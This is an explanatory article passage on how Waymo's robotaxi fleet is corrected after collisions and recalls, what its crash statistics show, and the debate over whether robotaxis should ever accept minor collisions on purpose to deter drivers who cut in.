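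Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well their results carry over to real roads. Before Sisask and colleagues can try their policy on the streets of Tartu, they have to improve its reward, train it at a larger scale and make it handle road users its sensors can't see.

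## What do robotaxi fleets learn from collisions on public roads?

Waymo's robotaxis drive on public roads with no safety driver on board. When one hits something, the company can use its log of what the sensors detected and what the software did to change the software in every car it owns. This work takes weeks or months and happens in offices and simulators, not in the car that crashed. In the United States, part of the process is on the public record because companies must report collisions and safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

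### Sixteen collisions with gates and chains

On 4 December 2022, a Waymo car ran into a chain or a gate. By late April 2024, Waymo cars had been in six more similar collisions, none of which hurt anyone. NHTSA noticed the pattern in the incident reports, opened an investigation on 13 May 2024 and sent Waymo a list of the seven cases ten days later. Waymo then told the agency about nine more that happened between February and December 2024.

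According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company had already identified these barriers as a weakness and was working on updates when the investigation began. The main fix came in a software release dated 7 November 2024, and every car had it by 26 December. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall only on 1 May 2025, to meet the company's reporting obligations. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles, none of which still needed repair.

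Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded after detecting it. Practice in a simulator that penalizes contact could correct software that detected a chain and drove on, but it wouldn't help software that never detected the chain if the simulator leaves out perception, as Gigaflow does. Waymo doesn't say how many of the 16 collisions were of each kind, and it left the form's field for the cause blank.

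The filing doesn't mention simulation either, although Waymo says it tests corrections in simulation before releasing them. For a collision with a chain, engineers could rebuild the driveway from the log, vary the light, the height of the chain and the car's speed, and run the old and new software through every version. One log would then give thousands of tests. Real collisions are far too few to learn from by trial and error alone. By comparison, the drone that Gandhi and colleagues crashed on purpose had 16 collisions in under four minutes.

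Waymo claims only that the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions. The last of the 16 happened on 11 December 2024, when only some cars had the update, and the filing does not specify whether the car involved was one of them.

### A school-bus fault that arrived in an update

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses. In one case that NHTSA investigated, the car pulled around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, then drove along its whole left side, past the extended stop arm.

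Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the problem to an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo's cars have features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the way.

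The fleet received this release in mid-September. The first known case occurred on 22 September, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring rather than through a collision or a fine. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo sent out an urgent update between 5 and 17 November. The repair began about six weeks after the first case, compared with almost two years for the gates and chains. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles because updating a whole fleet together can spread a fault to thousands of cars at once.

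Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more violations after Waymo assured it on 5 November that the updates were in place. In one, a student was still in the road. Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the updates.

That explanation can't account for later cases. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan. According to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, the assistant answered "No" and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the error was not unusual for that stop. A better driving policy might not have prevented it, because a person's answer was part of the decision. The board has since added a case from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating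 another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

In November 2026, NHTSA began checking whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known violations came after the fix. Either the repair left some of the problem in place or there was more than one problem. The violation rate may still have fallen, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period since the repair is almost a year, including the summer holidays. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, though violations that nobody reports don't lead to citations.

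Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon is harsher in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, where he counts two failed fixes and estimates that Waymo's cars commit school-bus violations at perhaps ten times the rate of human drivers. He calls the estimate rough, and it is hard to check without knowing how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the company's filing doesn't include the numbers.

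### When the remedy is to stay off the road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but kept driving. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and changes to their maps. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because of this one event, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

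This was much faster than either earlier repair, but it didn't improve the driving. A car that met deep water despite the restrictions could presumably make the same mistake. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it reminded Waymo that the company still had to describe a permanent remedy.

Robotaxis can make mistakes in freeway construction zones once restrictions end. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May cases to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo limited freeway driving, started releasing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on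 25 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were slowing traffic in a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's motor vehicle department called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

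| Problem | Vehicles recalled | Events described | Remedy | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | 1,212 | 16 collisions | New software | Waymo claims fewer collisions |
| Passing school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | New software | Violations continued |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 car drove on into water | Limits on where and when cars drive | Permanent remedy pending in May 2026 |
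| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 cars entered | Limits, then new software | New incidents from October |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 incidents | No freeway driving | Software pending in November 2026 |

Only the gate and chain cases involved collisions. The other recalls in the table began with driving that could have led to one, so the fleet learns from near misses and traffic violations as well as from collisions. Cars in a fleet can also make the same mistake. Seven entered closed lanes on one day because they were running similar software in the same area, whereas one human driver's mistake at a row of cones is a poor guide to what the next driver will do.

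A sixth recall, filed the same day as the one for closed lanes, did follow a collision. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Waymo car was obeying a police officer's hand signals when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

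### How much of this is reinforcement learning?

Waymo doesn't mention reinforcement learning in any of its recall filings. A software update could come from a new rule, better training data for the sensors, more practice in a simulator or a mixture of these. In the school-bus fault, one goal (don't block the bus) seems to have outweighed another (stay put while the lights flash). Either a badly weighted reward or hand-written priorities can produce this kind of conflict, and Waymo doesn't say which it used.

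Waymo and Tesla both confirm that they use reinforcement learning, but neither has published its reward function or the size of its collision penalty. As a result, outsiders can't apply the calculation that Knox and colleagues made for research papers to a commercial car. The companies also don't reveal how many real incidents they turn into practice scenes.

Waymo says the policy changes between releases, not during a trip. The way it defines recalls is consistent with this. Waymo lists the cars affected by the school-bus fault as those running any release from 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the 5 November release. That definition would make little sense if each car had been adjusting its own policy from its own experience. Wayve's Twizy did learn on board, but on a private road with a safety driver.

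A car that learned in service would also be hard to test, because its policy might change by the day after engineers checked it. Two cars from the same production line could learn different rules about who goes first at the parked vans.

The rules address this indirectly. US federal law deals mainly with problems after they occur. A company doesn't need NHTSA's approval before it releases a new driving policy, but it must report crashes and defects, and the agency can revisit a remedy that seems to fail. In Europe, a new type of vehicle needs approval before sale. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU applies, requires manufacturers to keep track of the software version behind each approved function and to check whether an update affects the approval. That procedure is designed for updates that the manufacturer issues, so it isn't obvious how it would apply to a car that changes its own policy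 between them. The EU's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale, including a duty to limit harmful feedback loops, but it exempts vehicles from most of its requirements and leaves them to vehicle law.

### What the crash figures show

Waymo's crash statistics are much more favourable than its list of recalls, but they don't count a car that illegally passes a school bus unless it hits someone. Waymo estimates that in 271.3 million driverless miles (437 million km) up to June 2026, its cars were in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. Calculated from the published differences and percentages, that is about three crashes instead of 58. For crashes with any injury, the reduction is 82%, or about 182 crashes instead of 1,023.

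The fleet has one serious crash every 90 million miles, which is too few to learn much from. In October 2025, when Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, that rate would have meant one about every ten months. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues predicted this shortage of examples, which is one reason Waymo has to rely on simulation and milder events.

The improvement differs greatly by type of crash. The table gives crashes with any reported injury.

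| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle rear-ending another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected with human drivers. A car can do much more to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead than to avoid being hit from behind. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found that Waymo's cars rear-end others 91% less often than human drivers do, according to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026).

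Together, the two sources give a rough estimate of how often other drivers hit Waymos from behind. Each two-vehicle rear-end crash has one vehicle in front and one behind, so ordinary cars would be hit in about 85 of the 169 expected cases and would hit someone else in the other 84. If Waymos hit others 91% less often, they did so in about eight of their 88 cases and were hit in the other 80. On this estimate, other drivers run into Waymos about as often as they run into ordinary cars. The sources cover different sets of crashes and define them differently, so the estimate can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

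Waymo makes these comparisons itself, though it publishes the underlying crash lists so that others can repeat them. It raises the injury crash figures for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. A more important limit is that the comparison covers only surface streets and excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes.

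IIHS's own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), compares only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and finds 68% fewer per mile for Waymo. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that injury crashes in the analysis were 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The agreement is reassuring but not fully independent, because IIHS also relies on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplies. IIHS considers the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles inadequate.

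Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, possibly because police there record crashes differently. In Austin its crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers', though the sample was small. Over the study's nearly 50 million Waymo miles, the Waymo was the striking vehicle in about 14% of police-reportable crashes, according to Auto Service World.

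### Hit from behind while standing still

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looks at individual crashes in Waymo's reports to NHTSA from 15 August 2025 to 16 March 2026. In that time, driverless Waymos were in 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
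| Another road user ran into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear responsibility | 4 |

In 24 of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or a traffic light. A better driving policy probably could not have prevented these crashes. Waymo supplied the descriptions and has an interest in how they read, but a rear-end impact at a red light leaves little room for interpretation.

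Most of the mistakes in the review involve excessive caution. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just after an entrance ramp. Four vehicles drove around it, but a fifth collided with a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (about 5 metres) onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, so a simulator that penalised only contact and lost time would have penalised it only for the delay.

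Other self-driving cars braked for something that may not have been there. One stopped because its software detected a possible emergency vehicle nearby, and another vehicle hit it from behind. Under the rule Cornelisse and colleagues used, the vehicle behind is at fault in such a collision, never the car that braked.

Standing still can also be the wrong response after a crash. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but rolled onto his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes. Two years earlier, a robotaxi from the rival company Cruise hit a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, but then pulled over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), when it should have stayed where it was. A car therefore has to establish where the person is before it decides whether to stay still or move.

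Only one of the 78 cases involved a moving Waymo that hit someone and could plausibly share the blame. On 23 January 2026, during morning drop-off near an elementary school in Santa Monica, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and was hit by the car, suffering minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, noting that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 mph before impact, which would have removed about seven eighths of its kinetic energy, and that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed.

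The car was under the 25 mph limit, but a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the braking that took the car from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped it completely from 15 mph in the same distance. Driving 2 mph slower would have helped more than the car's very quick reaction did. A policy can learn that kind of caution only if its training scenes include children hidden behind parked cars and the reward for progress is small enough to make slowing down worthwhile.

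### The move towards assertive driving

A robotaxi that is cautious everywhere holds up traffic, and people who know that it always yields can take advantage of it. In 2025, Waymo managers said publicly that they had made the cars more assertive because overly passive driving disrupted busy city streets.

The school-bus recall shows how such a change can go wrong. Moving aside to let a city bus pull out is considerate and keeps traffic flowing, but doing the same beside a school bus that is letting children off is dangerous. A small change in the software's predictions was enough to make the cars do it in both situations. Waymo's remedy explicitly ranks staying still for a school bus above not blocking it.

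Tesla gives drivers a choice of profiles for its driver-assistance system, from gentle to aggressive. These profiles aren't evidence that Tesla uses Gigaflow's reward conditioning, because a speed margin and following distance set by hand would look much the same to a passenger.

US regulators have objected to an assertive driving setting that broke a specific traffic law. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a feature let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) when the software detected nobody else at the junction. The simulated cars in Tartu learned similar behavior in training, but Tesla built it in deliberately and removed it with a software update.

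Regulators have responded more mildly to speed. In October 2025, Tesla introduced a profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its next most aggressive setting. NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather information, and stressed that the person behind the wheel remains responsible for obeying traffic law. A robotaxi has no one behind the wheel, so Waymo has to choose how assertive its cars are and is responsible for the result.

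## Should a car ever accept a minor collision on purpose?

If people know that a robotaxi will always brake for them, they can cut in front of it or step into its path and save a few seconds at almost no risk. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, has suggested a drastic remedy in which an empty robotaxi with the right of way would, very rarely, brake a little less than it could and let a low-speed collision happen. Unlike simulated crashes, which change the car's policy, this collision would teach the human driver instead.

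### Why people might stop giving way

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball's (2016) summary of his journal article, compares a crossing without signals to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians nearly always give way today, even when they have priority, because they would be hurt far worse in a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car removes most of the doubt about whether it will stop, so people can cross whenever they like as long as it has room to stop.

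A car that always brakes is at a disadvantage because other drivers know in advance that it will give way. A column from INFORMS (2011), a professional society for operations research, describes a version of the game of chicken in which each driver moves 20 metres closer at every turn. If one driver learns that the other always swerves two seconds before impact, the best response is to keep going until 1.9 seconds before impact.

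There is some evidence that people take advantage of vehicles that always stop for them. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of driverless minibuses that ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once local pedestrians and drivers learned that the minibuses stopped for any obstacle, they regularly pushed in front of them. Some pedestrians did it for fun, while the passengers were on their way to work. But in a British trial beside the Thames, people sharing a path with small passenger vehicles tended to move aside for them, according to TRL, a transport research organisation.

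Neither result transfers easily to robotaxis, which drive faster. Templeton estimates that a car needs about 3 metres to stop from 15 km/h and 20 metres from 50 km/h, so a car travelling at 50 km/h will probably hit anyone who steps out 10 metres ahead, however careful its software is. Waymo's move towards assertive driving in 2025 shows that too much caution was a practical problem, but it doesn't show how often people exploited that caution. Counting how often drivers cut in on robotaxis and on ordinary cars on the same streets would provide much better evidence.

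### Chicken, one step at a time

Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled this kind of encounter as a game called Sequential Chicken. Two players, which can be two cars or a car and a pedestrian, approach a crossing point at right angles. On each turn, both secretly choose to move one or two squares, then move at the same time. Each turn carries a small penalty for the time it takes, and a collision carries a far larger one. The players can see each other's positions but have no other way to communicate, and neither can stop.

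We can solve the game by working backwards from the end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player loses 1 point for each turn and 100 for a collision, and that the players collide if they reach the crossing on the same turn. When both are two squares away, they miss each other only if one goes fast and the other slow. If both go fast, they collide at once, and if both go slow, they collide on the next turn. Neither has any reason to be the one who slows down, so the best strategy they can share is to go fast about half the time, and they collide in half of their meetings.

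From three squares away, each does best to go fast 34% of the time. Both go fast in 11% of meetings, and a collision is then unavoidable. Both go slow in 44%, which puts them two squares away with a 50% chance of colliding. Together that makes 33%. Repeating the calculation for longer approaches gives:

| Squares from the crossing | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 20% |
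| 5 | 13% |

A longer approach gives the players more chances to break the tie, which reduces the risk of a collision but never to zero. The game also has solutions in which one particular player always yields. Fox and colleagues exclude these where they can, because two strangers have no way to agree on who should yield. They conclude that when position is the only signal, the best behavior for both players must include some chance of a collision.

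In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, a review of this line of work, Camara and Fox (2022) describe the chance of a collision as a credible threat. A car that always yields may never get through a busy area, but pedestrians have a reason to let a car pass if it occasionally doesn't yield. Whoever would be hurt more in a collision yields more often, which puts pedestrians at a disadvantage.

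Sequential Chicken has no rule about who goes first, so it describes places where nobody clearly has priority. It doesn't show that a car has to hit anyone where people follow such a rule. At the parked vans, a shared rule removed the collisions altogether. Real cars can also stop, flash their lights or sound a horn. Templeton is concerned with a different case, in which the other driver breaks the rule because they know the robotaxi will brake.

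### How much do people mind a collision?

The threat of a collision works only if people care about avoiding one. Leeds and Lincoln researchers tried to measure this in their 2018 study, in which 16 people played the researchers' game, Sequential Chicken, in pairs on a board. The pairs collided more often when they played for chocolates (two for the winner, one for the loser and none for either after a collision) than when they played without prizes. The players seemed to care more about saving time than about avoiding a collision.

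In *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles*, Camara, Cosar and colleagues (2020) then had pairs of volunteers walk towards the same point while a lidar sensor tracked them. The result was equally odd, because the volunteers' behaviour in the 14 usable encounters implied that they minded a collision less than one short turn of delay. They knew that bumping into each other in a laboratory would do no harm, and they probably wanted to win.

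The answer changed completely in virtual reality, where people crossed in front of a simulated car. Camara and Fox report that these participants acted as if almost no amount of saved time was worth a collision. This result is more believable, and it weakens the case for deliberate contact with pedestrians, since people that cautious hardly need a further threat. Drivers inside a steel car may be less cautious.

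### One time in a hundred

Templeton (2019), in *How's how robocars might drive in the most chaotic of cities*, limits his proposal to collisions with other drivers and rules out hitting pedestrians. The robotaxi must be empty, and its software must be very certain that the law is on its side. The car would brake hard enough to avoid a serious impact but still allow a dent. In the discussion below the article, he adds that nobody should be following closely and that the contact should be at no more than bumper-car speed. He calls the idea extreme and would use it only in cities where the problem had become extreme.

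Write p for the probability that the robotaxi doesn't yield, c for what the contact costs the other driver, and g for what that driver gains by cutting in. Cutting in no longer pays when

pc > g

Suppose cutting in carries a 1 in 100 chance of a collision that costs $2,000 to repair. The expected cost is $20. If cutting in saves three seconds and the driver values time at $30 an hour, the gain is 2.5 cents, so the expected cost is 800 times the gain. The expected cost would still exceed the gain at any chance of collision above 1 in 80,000.

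The real chance would be well below 1 in 100, because many cut-ins wouldn't meet Templeton's conditions. If half the robotaxis are empty and the other conditions hold in a tenth of cases, p drops to 1 in 2,000 and the expected cost to $1, which is still 40 times the gain. Insurance would reduce the expected cost further by paying for most of the damage, though the driver could also face a fine, a delay and a higher premium.

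The weak point is that drivers don't know their chance of being hit when they cut in. If it is 1 in 2,000, a driver who cuts in 50 times has a 97.5% chance of never being hit, and will reasonably conclude that cutting in is safe. Templeton relies on drivers hearing about the collisions from others. Until they do, if drivers cut in on a fleet's cars 10,000 times a day, the fleet would have about five deliberate collisions a day.

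His best argument is that human drivers already pose this threat without meaning to. Anyone who cuts in front of a human driver has to leave some room, because the human might react slowly or refuse to give way. If the human fails to stop, people generally blame the driver who cut in, since nobody can prove that the human could have braked in time, whereas a robotaxi's log can prove that the robotaxi could have. Templeton asks why a robotaxi should always have to stop when doing so rewards the drivers who behave worst. He doubts that bluffing can replace the threat, because everyone will eventually know that it is a bluff.

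### A fleet that remembers

Someone who cuts in on other drivers will probably never meet most of them again, but a fleet of robotaxis can recognise the car's number plate. Templeton proposes that robotaxis record who cuts in on them and yield less readily to repeat offenders. He compares this to tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

Tit for tat is famous for its success in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player whose partner cheats does better by cheating back. Chicken has different payoffs. If another car is already coming through, a robotaxi that refuses to yield causes a crash, which leaves both the company and the other driver worse off than if it had braked. Because braking is always the better choice at that moment, the threat to retaliate is believable only if the company has committed its software to it in advance.

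Remembering each car's behaviour does help with drivers who cut in by mistake. They can't be deterred, because they aren't cutting in for gain, yet a random 1-in-100 rule would hit them as often as anyone else. Suppose a careful driver cuts in by accident in 1% of encounters and a pushy one cuts in during 10%. If the fleet acts only after five cut-ins in 100 encounters, it will identify about 98% of pushy drivers and wrongly flag 0.3% of careful ones. But this takes 100 encounters with each car, and several people may share a car. Camara and Fox also note that European data-protection law requires consent for processing data on individuals.

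In a later article, *Self-driving cars can use game theory to generate a better vehicle code*, Templeton (2020) proposes that robotaxis still remember repeat offenders, but stop making room for them instead of accepting collisions. The robotaxis would do nothing illegal. Similarly, if one company's cars kept cutting in, every other fleet could stop doing them favours. This version fits tit for tat much better, because a robotaxi loses little by withholding a favour.

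### Can a car be sure of hitting gently?

A small error in braking makes a large difference to a low-speed impact. If a robotaxi is doing 30 km/h when another car cuts in and stops 4.5 metres ahead, braking at 7.7 m/s² just avoids contact, while braking at 7.5 m/s² leads to an impact at 5 km/h. If the road is slippery and the brakes deliver 10% less than 7.5 m/s², the impact is at nearly 11 km/h, with four and a half times the energy. The robotaxi would have to give up its safety margin to hit the other car at the intended speed.

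Richard Hershberger, a commenter on the 2019 article, doubts that software could produce only minor dents. He also asks what happens if the bump causes a second collision, for example by pushing a car into another lane. Templeton answers that the robotaxi would act only when nobody is close behind or beside it. That reduces the risk of a second collision, but Hershberger's point still holds because the first collision creates that risk.

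Another commenter, FKA, raises the safety of the people inside the other car. Templeton accepts that a robotaxi may not be able to see a child on the back seat, but he expects the low speed to protect everyone. He says that children ride bumper cars, and that real cars have better bumpers. FKA replies that bumper-car rides warn off a long list of people, many of whom travel in ordinary cars.

Templeton also describes a case in which contact might prevent harm. A car cuts in front of a robotaxi while another follows close behind. Braking as hard as possible avoids the car in front but may cause a rear-end crash, which is already the most common kind of injury crash for Waymo. Braking less hard might mean lightly touching the car in front but avoiding the rear-end crash. FKA wouldn't want to punish a company for a reasonable decision there. But this case doesn't support deterrence, because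 the robotaxi would be choosing the smaller of two immediate harms and would do the same even if nobody heard about it.

### Is it legal?

Templeton acknowledges that some places require drivers to avoid a crash even when they have right of way, and suggests changing those laws slightly. FKA doubts that any place allows drivers to let an avoidable crash happen. In FKA's view, a company that could safely avoid a crash and chooses not to has committed an intentional wrong, which is also a crime in the United States. FKA argues that a defence of necessity covers harm done to prevent a more immediate harm, not harm done to improve other people's driving in the long run.

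FKA also mentions the "eggshell plaintiff", a legal term for someone who is unusually easy to injure. Whoever injures such a person is liable for the whole injury, even if most people would not have been hurt. A company that expected to pay $2,000 for a bumper could therefore end up paying for a serious neck injury.

Templeton thinks it is unclear how police and courts would treat a robotaxi that braked, but less than it could have. Human drivers get the benefit of the doubt, and he would like robotaxis to have it too. But there is real doubt about whether a human driver held back on purpose, whereas a robotaxi's code would contain the instruction not to brake fully. The advance commitment that makes the threat believable is also evidence of intent.

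Camara and Fox report that the UK's Law Commission, which advises on changes to the law, considered Sequential Chicken in its work on automated vehicles. They warn that if a deliberately programmed collision killed someone, the law might treat it as premeditated, which could make it murder rather than manslaughter. They also consider the legality of much milder penalties unclear.

These are arguments about the law, not rulings. FKA cites no statute or court case, and Camara and Fox are transport and computing researchers. They agree that intention matters, and Templeton's proposal depends on it.

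### Cheaper ways to be taken seriously

The deterrence condition suggests that contact is unnecessary. If a driver gains 2.5 cents by cutting in, the penalty doesn't need to be large, and a mild penalty that comes every time can deter as well as a severe one that almost never comes. The table compares possible penalties for that driver. The figure for the horn is invented, and the police example is from FKA.

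| Response to a cut-in | Chance | Cost to the driver | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate contact | 1 in 100 | $2,000 | $20 |
| Deliberate contact, under Templeton's conditions | 1 in 2,000 | $2,000 | $1 |
| Police officer riding in the robotaxi | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 |
| Sounding the horn | Every time | $0.10 | $0.10 |

All four exceed the gain. With a fine, a police officer can also judge whether the driver made an honest mistake, an advantage the table leaves out.

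Robotaxis could also report offenders. Templeton suggests saving the video and taking only the worst cases to prosecutors, and says he would prefer this to deliberate contact. One commenter objects that courts in many places readily dismiss traffic tickets based on someone else's video, partly because it is hard to prove who was driving. FKA proposes using the reports to decide where police should watch, and sending first-time offenders a letter with a picture.

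FKA's main alternative is to drive assertively. At an all-way stop, a robotaxi can start to pull out when its turn comes, so other drivers can see that it is going. In a queue, it can follow the car ahead more closely than a person safely could, because it reacts faster. If someone cuts in anyway, FKA estimates the loss at about five seconds. Templeton replies that one delay may be trivial, but in heavy traffic a whole line of cars could nose in one after another. That objection is fair in some cities, and only measurements of the delay there could show whether assertive driving is enough.

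Camara and Fox look for mild penalties that would also work on pedestrians. They mention horns and water jets, but chose to explore personal space, since people feel uncomfortable when something comes too close. Their model works out where a pedestrian has to trust a car to brake. The car can no longer stop if it is closer than

vt + v²/2μg

where v is its speed, t its reaction time, μ the grip between tyres and road, and g now stands for gravity. A pedestrian walking at speed u can cross in front of a car of width w without relying on the brakes if the car is farther away than vw/u. Take a car 1.9 metres wide doing 5 m/s (18 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a grip of 0.7, and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s. The car can't stop within about 3.3 metres, and the pedestrian can get clear beyond about 6.8 metres. Between those distances, the pedestrian depends on the car.

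A car could make someone uncomfortable without touching them by driving into that zone before stopping. Intimidating pedestrians this way is riskier than sounding the horn, because the car has little room for error and could hit the person if they trip or the road is wet. The tactic would also frighten people who are slow to cross through no fault of their own.

Another option is to make robotaxis look like ordinary cars. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that people can exploit a self-driving car only if they can recognise it. Suppose half the cars on a street have human drivers, and one human driver in 1,000 would fail to stop. Someone who can't tell the cars apart faces a 1-in-2,000 risk with each car, the same as under Templeton's conditions, and no robotaxi has to hit anyone. But rooftop sensors are hard to hide, and the protection relies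 on some human drivers being dangerous, so it fades as human drivers become rarer.

Millard-Ball considers changing the street instead. A city could put up fences and punish jaywalking to keep traffic moving, or it could let people walk freely in busy centres and have cars drop passengers at the edge. If pedestrians can safely cross anywhere, everyone on foot benefits from some of the behaviour that a robotaxi company counts as exploitation.

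### Could a policy learn this without being told?

A car trained by reinforcement learning could easily learn not to yield. Two cars that choose at random whether to go or wait at the parked vans sometimes both go, even though a collision is far worse for them than waiting. Each goes because going is rewarded often enough, not to teach the other car anything, and the collisions are a side effect.

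Deterrence is harder to learn because its benefit comes later and often goes to a different car. A robotaxi that accepts a dent today loses reward immediately, while another car in the fleet gains when the same driver waits next week. Typical training doesn't connect the two. With a discount of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a reward one minute away keeps only about 0.2% of its value, and in most of the simulators described earlier, the episode ends before then. The next episode has new drivers who don't remember the previous one.

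Engineers could change this by simulating drivers who remember the fleet over many encounters, and by rewarding the policy for the whole fleet's progress. If the collision penalty were low enough, training might then produce something like Templeton's rule without anyone writing it. The rule would be hard to spot, because a policy that fails to brake fully once in 2,000 cut-ins looks much like one with a rare fault. The result would also depend on how the simulated drivers respond to being hit. Real drivers might cut in less, but they might also get angry and harass robotaxis, which FKA considers likely if people come to dislike the companies.

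### Who agreed to the risk?

Templeton proposes using empty cars for these collisions, and suggests that a few volunteers with racing-style seatbelts might accept the occasional bump. Those volunteers could consent to the risk. The driver who cuts in chooses to break a rule but hasn't agreed to a private company's penalty for it, and that driver's passengers haven't chosen anything. Limiting the collisions to empty robotaxis protects the company's customers but still puts other people at risk of injury.

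Fines and deliberate collisions both punish drivers who never agreed to the penalty. But a legislature sets the amount of a fine, and the driver can contest it before paying. In a deliberate collision, the company decides who was in the wrong and carries out the penalty within a second or two. If its software has misjudged who had right of way, the driver can recover the cost of repairs on appeal, but an appeal can't undo an injury.
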